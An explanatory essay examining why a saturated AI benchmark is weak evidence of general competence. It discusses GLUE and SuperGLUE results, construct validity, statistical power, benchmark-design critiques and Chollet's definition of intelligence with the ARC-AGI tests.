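# Why a saturated AI benchmark is weak evidence of general competence

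## What benchmark saturation is and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which many researchers use to compare AI systems. The items may be exam questions, programming problems or pairs of sentences. The scoring rule, or metric, turns a system's answers into a number, such as the percentage correct, and the organisers usually publish these numbers in a ranking called a leaderboard. Benchmarks influence a good deal of AI research, but they can become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

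Many people take saturation as a sign of general competence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. Critics have argued since about 2019 that this inference is mistaken, or at least much weaker than it looks. They dispute what a score is evidence for, so someone could accept all their arguments and still believe, on other grounds, that AI systems have become very capable.

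In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) define a task as a skill that researchers want a system to demonstrate, and a benchmark as an attempt to measure that skill with a particular dataset and metric. For example, judging whether one sentence follows from another is a task, and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs scored by accuracy, is a benchmark for it. They add that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully.

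### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) dates from April 2018. It puts nine existing English-language tests on one leaderboard and averages the results into a single number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) describes how researchers came to treat GLUE and its successor as a general marker of progress in language processing.

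The best average score on GLUE rose quickly, from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019) published a human score of 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet*. They called this figure conservative because their human subjects were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported in *SuperGLUE* that the top system had reached 88.4 by early July, although it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

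SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks, on which humans scored 89.8. BERT, a Google language model that had done well on GLUE, started at 69.0. According to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), Facebook's RoBERTa reached 84.6 in under three months, and Google's T5 reached 88.9 in under three more. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score with 89.9 at the end of December 2020, and an ensemble (several trained copies that pool their answers) scored 90.3 a week later. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that beating the human average did not mean beating humans on every task. The results for individual tasks in the table, taken from *DeBERTa* (2020), support this. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their mean.

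| Task | What the system must do | Humans | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark which of several answers are true | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name from a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| CB | Judge whether a text implies a clause inside it | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 98.4 |
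| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word keeps its sense | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Judge whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

Humans lead on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa has the higher average only because of MultiRC, and without that task humans would lead by 93.1 to 92.3. The human scores are also unreliable on the tasks where DeBERTa wins. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the human BoolQ score comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while systems answered all of it. The ReCoRD workers earned $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported what the MultiRC annotators earned.

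*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculates the SuperGLUE scores with a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average, which puts humans back ahead of DeBERTa, 88.7 to 87.6. The order reverses because the recalculation also includes two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. Over the eight tasks above, the geometric mean still puts DeBERTa ahead, 89.9 to 89.1. The claim of "superhuman" performance on SuperGLUE therefore depended on which items were averaged, and it was never very firm because the human baselines were weak.

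Simple test cases provided a second kind of evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, used a shortcut. The models would answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all of its words. In MNLI's training data, this shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so training does little to discourage it. McCoy and colleagues then generated pairs on which the shortcut fails, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge". BERT was right on 0% of pairs of this type, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

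*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) similarly tested models on another GLUE task, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. The small versions of BERT and RoBERTa both had about 91% accuracy on the task. Yet when two questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, BERT failed 98% of the test pairs and RoBERTa failed 34%. Neither model was among the systems at the top of the leaderboard, but the strongest systems of mid-2019 also had trouble with difficult constructions. Wang and colleagues reported that these systems scored 0.42 on a correlation scale on GLUE's own diagnostic set, against 0.80 for humans.

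Newer models may be less brittle on old benchmarks. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 24 versions of each item, with rewordings, different worked examples or random characters added. On film-review sentiment, where accuracy was 95–97%, the models gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81–94% of items. If errors had been independent at that accuracy, the figure would have been 33–54%. This is evidence that a near-ceiling score can go with steady performance, but it covers only open models and changes that preserve meaning. McCoy and colleagues had kept the words and changed the meaning. A model that relies on word overlap could fail that test and still answer consistently under many kinds of rewording.

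### The inference in steps

The reasoning from a saturated benchmark to general AI usually goes by in a sentence. Written out, it has four lines:

1. The system scores near the benchmark's ceiling.
2. So it is good at the task.
3. So it has the general ability for which the task stands.
4. So the field is nearer to general AI.

In its conclusion, *DeBERTa* calls its SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI". The next sentence withdraws much of this claim by denying that the model has human-level intelligence in language understanding.

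Bowman and Dahl challenge the inference from the score to skill at the task, arguing that the benchmarks of the time were too easy, too noisy and too full of accidental cues for a high score to guarantee even that narrow skill. Raji and colleagues challenge the inference from the task to a general ability. Their objection would apply even to a flawless dataset, since they doubt that any finite collection of tasks can represent "language understanding" as a whole. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known set of puzzle benchmarks, objects to counting skill as intelligence at all. He argues that developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data, so what matters is how efficiently a system acquires skill at new ones. His objection most directly challenges the last inference. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training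 data, weakens the first inference, because the score may then reflect memory.

These objections weaken the score's support for the conclusion, but they do not show that the conclusion is false. Their effects compound, so if each of the three steps in the inference had a 0.8 probability of holding given the one before, all three would hold about half the time.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

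Psychologists face the same problem when they test people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly and that testers must infer from results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Their example was a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation directly shows how well the test predicts sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. For example, the tester might find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but hardly correlate with vocational aims, and the latter finding counts against the ambition explanation.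 McCoy and colleagues' experiment likewise tested a rival explanation, that a high MNLI score measured attention to shared words, and did not rule it out for BERT.

Several kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the whole construct and not just a part that is easy to test. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an outside measure of the thing people care about, now or later. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with other tests of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that they do not correlate with tests of unrelated ones. (Cronbach and Meehl treated content and criterion validity as separate from construct validity; current writers on AI tend to put all four under one roof.)

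Benchmarks can fall short on any of these. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a survey of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight or self-replication, both of which are on the EU AI Act's list of capabilities. This is a gap in content that no score on the existing questions can fill. On discriminant validity, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points to earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score, so it is unclear what those benchmarks measure beyond capability. Benchmark designers often don't show that their benchmarks are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

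According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people aim at it. Leaderboards deliberately make benchmark scores a target, and the problem grows with time. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Its familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, as quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*.

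### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the most systematic count of saturation so far. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again.

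The saturation index measures this as $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty expected in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (about 48%) had an index of 0.7 or above, which is classed as high or very high saturation.

The exact share is less reliable than the general picture. Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items, to stop a few huge datasets from dominating. For a 10,000-item test with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 88%, their formula assumes 100 items and returns an index of about 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be practically zero. When they checked this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation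 of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so five models clustered at 30% would count as highly saturated, and some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

The share of benchmarks that are saturated rises from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression with many other properties. Part of the effect of size is built in, because size enters the saturation index through the uncertainty term. Popularity, measured by citations, no longer predicted saturation after an adjustment for age.

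Two popular safeguards, open-ended answers and private test sets, made no visible difference to saturation. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with multiple-choice or similar formats. Only four benchmarks in the sample had private test sets, too few to settle much, but GLUE and SuperGLUE fit the finding, since both kept their test answers private and still saturated. Keeping the answers private stops a system from memorising them, but developers can still tune their systems over time to the kind of question the benchmark contains.

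### A worn-out test and a mastered ability

People use "saturated" to mean either that a test has stopped separating systems or that the systems have mastered the ability. The disputed inference depends largely on moving from the first sense to the second. Anyone can check the first by looking at the spread of scores on a leaderboard, but the second also requires construct validity. Akhtar and colleagues state that saturation is neutral in itself, since it may well signal mastery on a valid benchmark but may hide weaknesses on a poor one. Of their 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems such as wrong labels or contamination. In slides presenting the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a capability is closed.

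Systems with similar benchmark scores can still differ in ways that matter. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model gpt-oss on BoolQ and found that their accuracy differed by one point. The larger model gave consistent answers across all 24 versions of an item for 78% of items, compared with 56% for the smaller one.

### Why percentage points are not units of ability

The size of a gain on a benchmark depends on which items the designer included, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent is not necessarily equal to a rise from 85 to 95, though people readily treat the two as equal. If 60 of 100 questions depend on the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 60 points. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) makes the related argument that plain accuracy treats every item alike, although correct answers to hard and easy items give different information about ability.

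Ho and colleagues model the relation between ability and score as an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha$ is the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%, a gain of 23 points. For a model three units above the difficulty, the same increase in capability raises the score from 95% to 98%, a gain of about 3 points.

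Ho and colleagues assume the shape of the curve and that a single number can capture capability, though they concede that the second assumption is not strictly true. They also set their unit by convention, using one benchmark as the reference. But the flattening at the top does not depend on these choices, because no score can exceed 100%. Bowman and Dahl make a similar point using error rates. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%, but detecting the smaller change takes about a hundred times as many test items.

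Neither a plateau near a benchmark's ceiling nor a jump in the middle of its range is therefore good evidence that the pace of progress has changed. Ho and colleagues expect that o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that they rate as clearly different in ability, would both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. For models that strong, a WinoGrande score establishes a minimum level of ability on that kind of question but reveals almost nothing about how far above it they are.

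## Two critiques from 2021: no dataset is general, and language benchmarks need repair

By early 2021 the best systems had saturated both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and two papers from that year differ on what should come next. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender, Amandalynne Paullada, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna reject the idea of a general benchmark. Bowman and Dahl want to repair benchmarks, and Samuel Bowman had himself helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE.

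The first paper takes its title from a 1974 Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system, with one for carrots and another for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" has the same flaw as the museum, because a finite collection that particular people assembled for particular reasons cannot represent an unlimited domain. They discuss only claims of generality within one kind of ability, such as vision, and not artificial general intelligence.

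### From shared tasks to general abilities

Raji and colleagues trace the mistake to a change in what researchers used benchmarks for. In the 1980s, people at IBM and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted the Common Task Framework, in which competitors worked from the same training data and a referee scored their systems. The framework was meant to replace impressive theories with measured performance. Its tasks were practical ones, such as transcribing speech or translating text, so anyone could judge whether the test resembled the job. A test of "general understanding" has no particular job to be compared with, and they think the framework now encourages the kind of inflated claim it once limited.

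Raji and colleagues find three faults in general benchmarks. The first is that the choice of tasks is arbitrary. A real test of a general ability would use tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability, but they see "samples of convenience". One example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to compare their systems. Its creators took the categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The categories therefore range from single dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", and critics later found slurs among the ones for people.

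Their other case is GLUE, whose tasks they say came from about 30 proposals by colleagues. Those proposals actually answered a public call for SuperGLUE, and Wang and colleagues describe rejecting many of them because of licences, complex formats or scores that were already too high. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) explain that they used existing datasets because the research community had implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. The correction doesn't help GLUE much, since an open call with stated criteria is, if anything, more systematic than choosing among datasets that are already popular. All nine GLUE tasks also require a judgment about one sentence or a pair of texts, and four of them are versions of deciding whether one text follows from another.

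The second fault is missing context. Every dataset comes from a particular place and time, and a claim to generality hides this. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that found 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Other researchers found that image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices. A system could therefore reach ImageNet's ceiling and still do badly on photographs from much of the world.

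The third fault is misuse by the community. Once researchers accept a benchmark as general, they compete for small gains on it and companies advertise the results. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better. Raji and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on averaging across datasets. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more, so a percentage point means something different in each case. Better habits could fix much of this without changing the datasets, so misuse is the weakest of the three arguments that a general benchmark is impossible.

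Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context, because they don't think that adding more tasks to a supposedly general benchmark would fix it. For broader questions, they recommend other methods. Researchers can build a test suite by listing the types of case a system should handle and writing items for each. They can also audit how results differ between groups. An audit of commercial face-analysis systems found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, a difference that couldn't be seen in the overall accuracy. Another method is to remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. The results of these methods are harder to turn into a ranking, which Raji and colleagues consider an advantage.

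### Finite tests and undefined populations

Every test samples from something larger, so a dataset's inability to contain everything does not by itself disqualify it as a benchmark. Raji and colleagues regard speech recognition as a proper subject for a benchmark, even though any such benchmark has a limited number of recordings out of endless possible utterances. If being finite disqualified a test, their own remedy would fail too.

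An opinion poll of a thousand people can describe millions of voters because the pollster first defines the population and then samples it at random. Nobody had defined a population of language tasks from which GLUE's nine could be a sample, so nobody could estimate how far the average score on those nine was likely to be from the average on all the others. This objection is much stronger than the objection that a benchmark is finite, and it doesn't apply to a benchmark whose designers can say what their items are a sample of.

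MNLI's 20,000 or so test items allow a precise estimate of how a system would do on more MNLI items, but for a claim about new tasks, the sample size is the number of tasks. On SuperGLUE, the DeBERTa ensemble led the human baseline by an average of 0.5 points, with individual tasks ranging from 9.1 points ahead to 4.1 behind. Even if the eight tasks had been a random sample, the standard error of that average would be about 1.4 points, nearly three times the lead. The result would then be very weak evidence of whether DeBERTa or the human annotators would do better on a ninth task.

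Later benchmarks have the same problem. *Position* (2025) observes that many attempts to probe general intelligence rely on large composite tests such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, without considering how the questions relate to intelligence. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), people use language models for so many things that no fixed benchmark can represent them all.

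Some researchers still think generality is measurable. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reject tests of "intelligence" because the concept has no stable definition, but they would measure generality directly, as the breadth and reliability of performance across many tasks. This is probably the most direct reply to Raji and colleagues. But someone must still choose the tasks, and even a broad selection can still be chosen for convenience. The choice would matter less if scores on very different tasks tended to rise and fall together, because almost any varied selection would give a similar answer.

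### Four criteria for a sound benchmark

Bowman and Dahl complain that experts easily find serious faults in systems that have saturated the benchmarks. They propose four criteria for benchmarks and believe that none then available for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

The first is validity. The items should cover the full range of language in the relevant domain, and a system should not be able to get a near-human score by using a shortcut. If a benchmark is valid, a clear gain on it should also appear on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same domain. Even a benchmark that meets this demanding standard is not guaranteed to predict performance on other tasks.

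The second criterion is reliable annotation, meaning that the answers in the scoring key should be correct. Careless errors are easy to fix with more annotators, but real disagreement is harder to resolve. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but Bowman and Dahl note that pedants and regulatory officials have argued that it does. They cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of items across several datasets that test this kind of inference.

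Ambiguous items can make a system look superhuman. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's items are ambiguous, 70% of people choose the majority answer on those items, and everyone agrees on the rest. If the answer key uses the majority answers, a typical person scores 94%. A system that has learned from the training data to predict the annotators' majority answer could score 100% without understanding the sentences any better than that person does.

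Another criterion is that benchmarks should not reward social bias. Text from the web or from paid contributors contains stereotypes, and a system can gain points by learning them. Bowman and Dahl suggest adding separate bias tests alongside the main benchmark. SuperGLUE already required such a test, but most papers left out the result. Bowman and Dahl also accept that a system can understand language well and still be prejudiced. A benchmark that fails this criterion may do harm, but its scores can still be good evidence of skill.

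The remaining criterion, statistical power, needs some arithmetic.

### How many items a small gain requires

Statistical power is the probability that a comparison will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%. Bowman and Dahl think a few thousand items would normally be enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. To detect a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same 5% of errors, they think a test needs about a hundred times as many. They cite *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020).

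A standard calculation gives a smaller increase. Suppose that the two systems answer separate random samples of items and that the significance level is 5%. For 80% power, the number of items per system is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The terms on top of the fraction are variances, which measure how much the results vary from item to item.

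| Rise in accuracy | Sum of variances | Squared difference | Items per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 81% | 0.314 | 0.0001 | about 25,000 |
| 98% to 98.1% | 0.038 | 0.000001 | about 300,000 |

The number of items needed therefore increases about twelvefold. Detecting a difference one-tenth the size would take a hundred times as many items if nothing else changed, which is presumably where the "two orders of magnitude" come from. But the variance also falls by a factor of about eight, because a system that is right 98% of the time gives less variable results than one that is right 80% of the time, and 100 divided by 8 is roughly 12.

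In practice both systems usually answer the same items, so fewer items are needed. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't help separate the systems, so the number needed depends on how often they disagree. Card and colleagues' estimates of agreement between strong systems on GLUE imply rates of about 87.5% in the first case and 98.4% in the second, which would require about 10,000 and 125,000 items. Bowman and Dahl's "few thousand" would be enough for the first comparison only if the systems agreed on around 96% of items, as two versions of the same model might.

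Many benchmarks were far too small to detect small gains. SST-2, the film-review task in GLUE, has 1,821 test items. With the best system at 97.2%, Card and colleagues estimated that the test could reliably detect only gains of at least 1.02 points, but papers that claimed a new record on it had reported an average gain of 0.57 points. A tie between two systems near the ceiling may therefore mean only that the test is too small to separate them. Larger tests are expensive to build. Bowman and Dahl calculate that writing 500,000 simple items and having ten people label each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

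### The case against collecting a model's failures

Some researchers responded to saturation by building tests out of items that current models get wrong. In the DynaBench project, annotators try to write items that fool a particular model. Such tests are bound to be hard at first. Bowman and Dahl object that difficulty for one model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test, and that these tests can reward other models for being different from that one instead of better.

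If model A gets 100 of 1,000 candidate items wrong and those 100 become the benchmark, A scores 0%. Suppose model B also gets 100 of the original items wrong, but A missed only 30 of the same items. B then scores 70% on the benchmark, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set. The benchmark leaves out the 70 items that only B gets wrong.

The method also removes whatever the first model already does well, even when that is an essential part of the task. Bowman and Dahl would still allow occasional contests to supplement an ordinary benchmark by comparing how hard it is to find failures in several systems.

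SuperGLUE has a mild form of the same problem. Its designers dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT, so the initial gap of about 21 points between BERT and humans partly reflects which tasks they kept.

### Where the two papers part

The papers agree more than their tone suggests. Raji and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl on the neglect of validity, and both groups would approve of a careful benchmark for a narrow task. Bowman and Dahl aim for a system that reliably understands everyday text within one well-posed task, one variety of language and one topic area.

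Bowman and Dahl disagree with Raji and colleagues mainly about using tests to represent something broader. Bowman and Dahl still want benchmarks that test "relatively general" language skills. They consider a trusted shared measure essential to progress, because without one, specialists can choose evaluations that hide a lack of progress. Raji and colleagues think that competing on such a measure narrows research and that no repair can make a benchmark general. Their views on what saturation shows are fairly compatible, because they challenge different steps in the inference from a saturated benchmark to general competence. Raji and colleagues' objection would still apply to a benchmark that met all four of Bowman and Dahl's criteria.

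One part of Bowman and Dahl's case has probably weakened with time. They concentrated on systems trained on many examples of a task and set aside tests that provide only a few. General-purpose models now usually attempt a benchmark with few examples or none, so they have less opportunity to pick up accidental cues from its training set. Benchmarks still need correct answers and enough items.

### Practice since 2021

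Criticism of benchmarks has become common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, covers about 110 critical publications, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The reviewers began their search with Raji and colleagues' paper and followed its references and citations, so the collection is a poor guide to how many researchers share these views.

Bean and colleagues, including Raji, studied what benchmark designers do. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model cut those to 522, and human reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each.

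The results on undefined populations are mixed. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to test, but nearly half of these definitions were contested, which leaves about 41% of articles with a widely accepted one. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. This can distort a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a high score would not predict how well a model handles large ones. But 55.2% of the benchmarks drew at least some items by defining a space of tasks and choosing deliberately within it, so designers can evidently do this when the subject is narrow enough.

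Statistical practice was worse. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems.

These figures describe what authors reported, so a benchmark may be better or worse than its paper suggests. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgments, and when two of them read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that validity still gets limited attention and that benchmark documentation often doesn't explicitly define the ability being measured.

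Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, propose judging claims instead of benchmarks. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, and a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. They distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a textbook, from a construct such as reasoning. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

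| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | The questions cover the subjects well, and the result holds in other settings where the claim is meant to apply |
| The system would do well on a PhD qualifying exam | All of the above, and evidence that GPQA scores predict exam scores |
| The system has a general ability to reason | All of the above, and evidence that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and do not just reflect knowledge or memory |

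GPQA's documentation partly supports the first claim, because experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. Salaudeen and colleagues find that most of the evidence needed for the third claim is missing.

They can be too generous in judging modest claims. They think success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra problems, because olympiad problems often involve such techniques. But the olympiad is for school students and does not require university mathematics, so even this small step needs checking by their own method, which is to give the system the textbook problems.

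The proposal is less strict than Raji and colleagues' position, since a benchmark that fails as a test of reasoning may still support a narrower claim. Under the proposal, a test can also be useful when nobody knows exactly what it measures. If olympiad scores reliably predicted linear algebra scores, people could use them to make that prediction without first agreeing on how to define mathematical reasoning.

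## Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, and the results on his own tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can increase it by building knowledge of the task into a system or giving it more training data, neither of which necessarily improves its ability to handle anything new. A test still measures skill if it predicts success at a related task, as a test of olympiad problems might predict success at linear algebra.

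Chollet's simplest example of skill without intelligence is a program with a table of past situations, each paired with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and repeats its response. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike any in the table. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were similar. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

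### Chess in people and in programs

In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning, search and several kinds of learning. The assumption was that a program would need these abilities to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without most of them. The program and the knowledge behind it were of little use except for similar board games.

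Chollet accepts that chess skill is evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general ability that would also work for many other skills. A program's skill may come from its engineers' knowledge or from more practice than a human lifetime allows. Whether skill is evidence of intelligence therefore depends on how the player acquired it.

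Critics of AI often face accusations of moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics saying "that's not thinking" whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever. Chollet replies that this accusation confuses a process with its product. Engineers who build a chess program show intelligence, and the program is only the product of their work. In his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. The reply is reasonable, but it commits him to crediting a system with intelligence if it succeeds at such a task.

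### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at new tasks a system gains from given prior knowledge and experience. He doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition. His formula for a system $IS$ that must reach a sufficient level of skill is

$$I_{IS,\,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

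Chollet defines all three quantities in the fraction in terms of a task's "solution", the shortest program that reaches the required skill. He measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

- The scope is the set of tasks $T$ under consideration. The formula averages over these tasks, weighting each by the required skill $\theta_T$ and by the value $\omega_T$ that people place on reaching it.
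- A curriculum $C$ is the series of situations, responses and feedback in the system's training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system to the required skill, weighted by its probability $P_C$.
- Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the system's starting state with the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. If that program already works on new situations, the difficulty is zero.
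- Priors, $P_{IS,T}$, are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start.
- Experience, $E$, is the relevant information in the training that is new to the system, on the same scale. If a slow learner needs the same information several times, it counts each time.

(Chollet's prose describes generalisation difficulty as the "explained" share of the solution, but his formula gives the unexplained share.)

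Suppose two learners start with the same priors, go through the same curriculum for one task and reach the required skill, but one learns more slowly. A developer gives a third system most of the solution in advance, which also lowers its generalisation difficulty because it has less left to work out. The value, skill and probability all equal 1, so only the fraction matters.

| Learner | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
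|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6/0.3 = 2 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 |
| Prepared in advance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three the same score. The first two rows fit Chollet's definitions only if the fast and slow learners reached the required skill with a program other than the shortest solution, which the definitions allow. A learner that arrived at the shortest solution would need all the information in it, so, barring lucky guesses, its priors and experience would add up to at least 1.

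Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given task, and Chollet himself says that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors instead. A fair test should state what knowledge it assumes, use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and leave no way to practise in advance.

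### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's first attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One task is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. The tasks assume only knowledge that people may have from birth, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, which psychologists call core knowledge. Chollet kept 200 of the tasks private.

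The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and gives their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a system that kept training during the test reached 53.5%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

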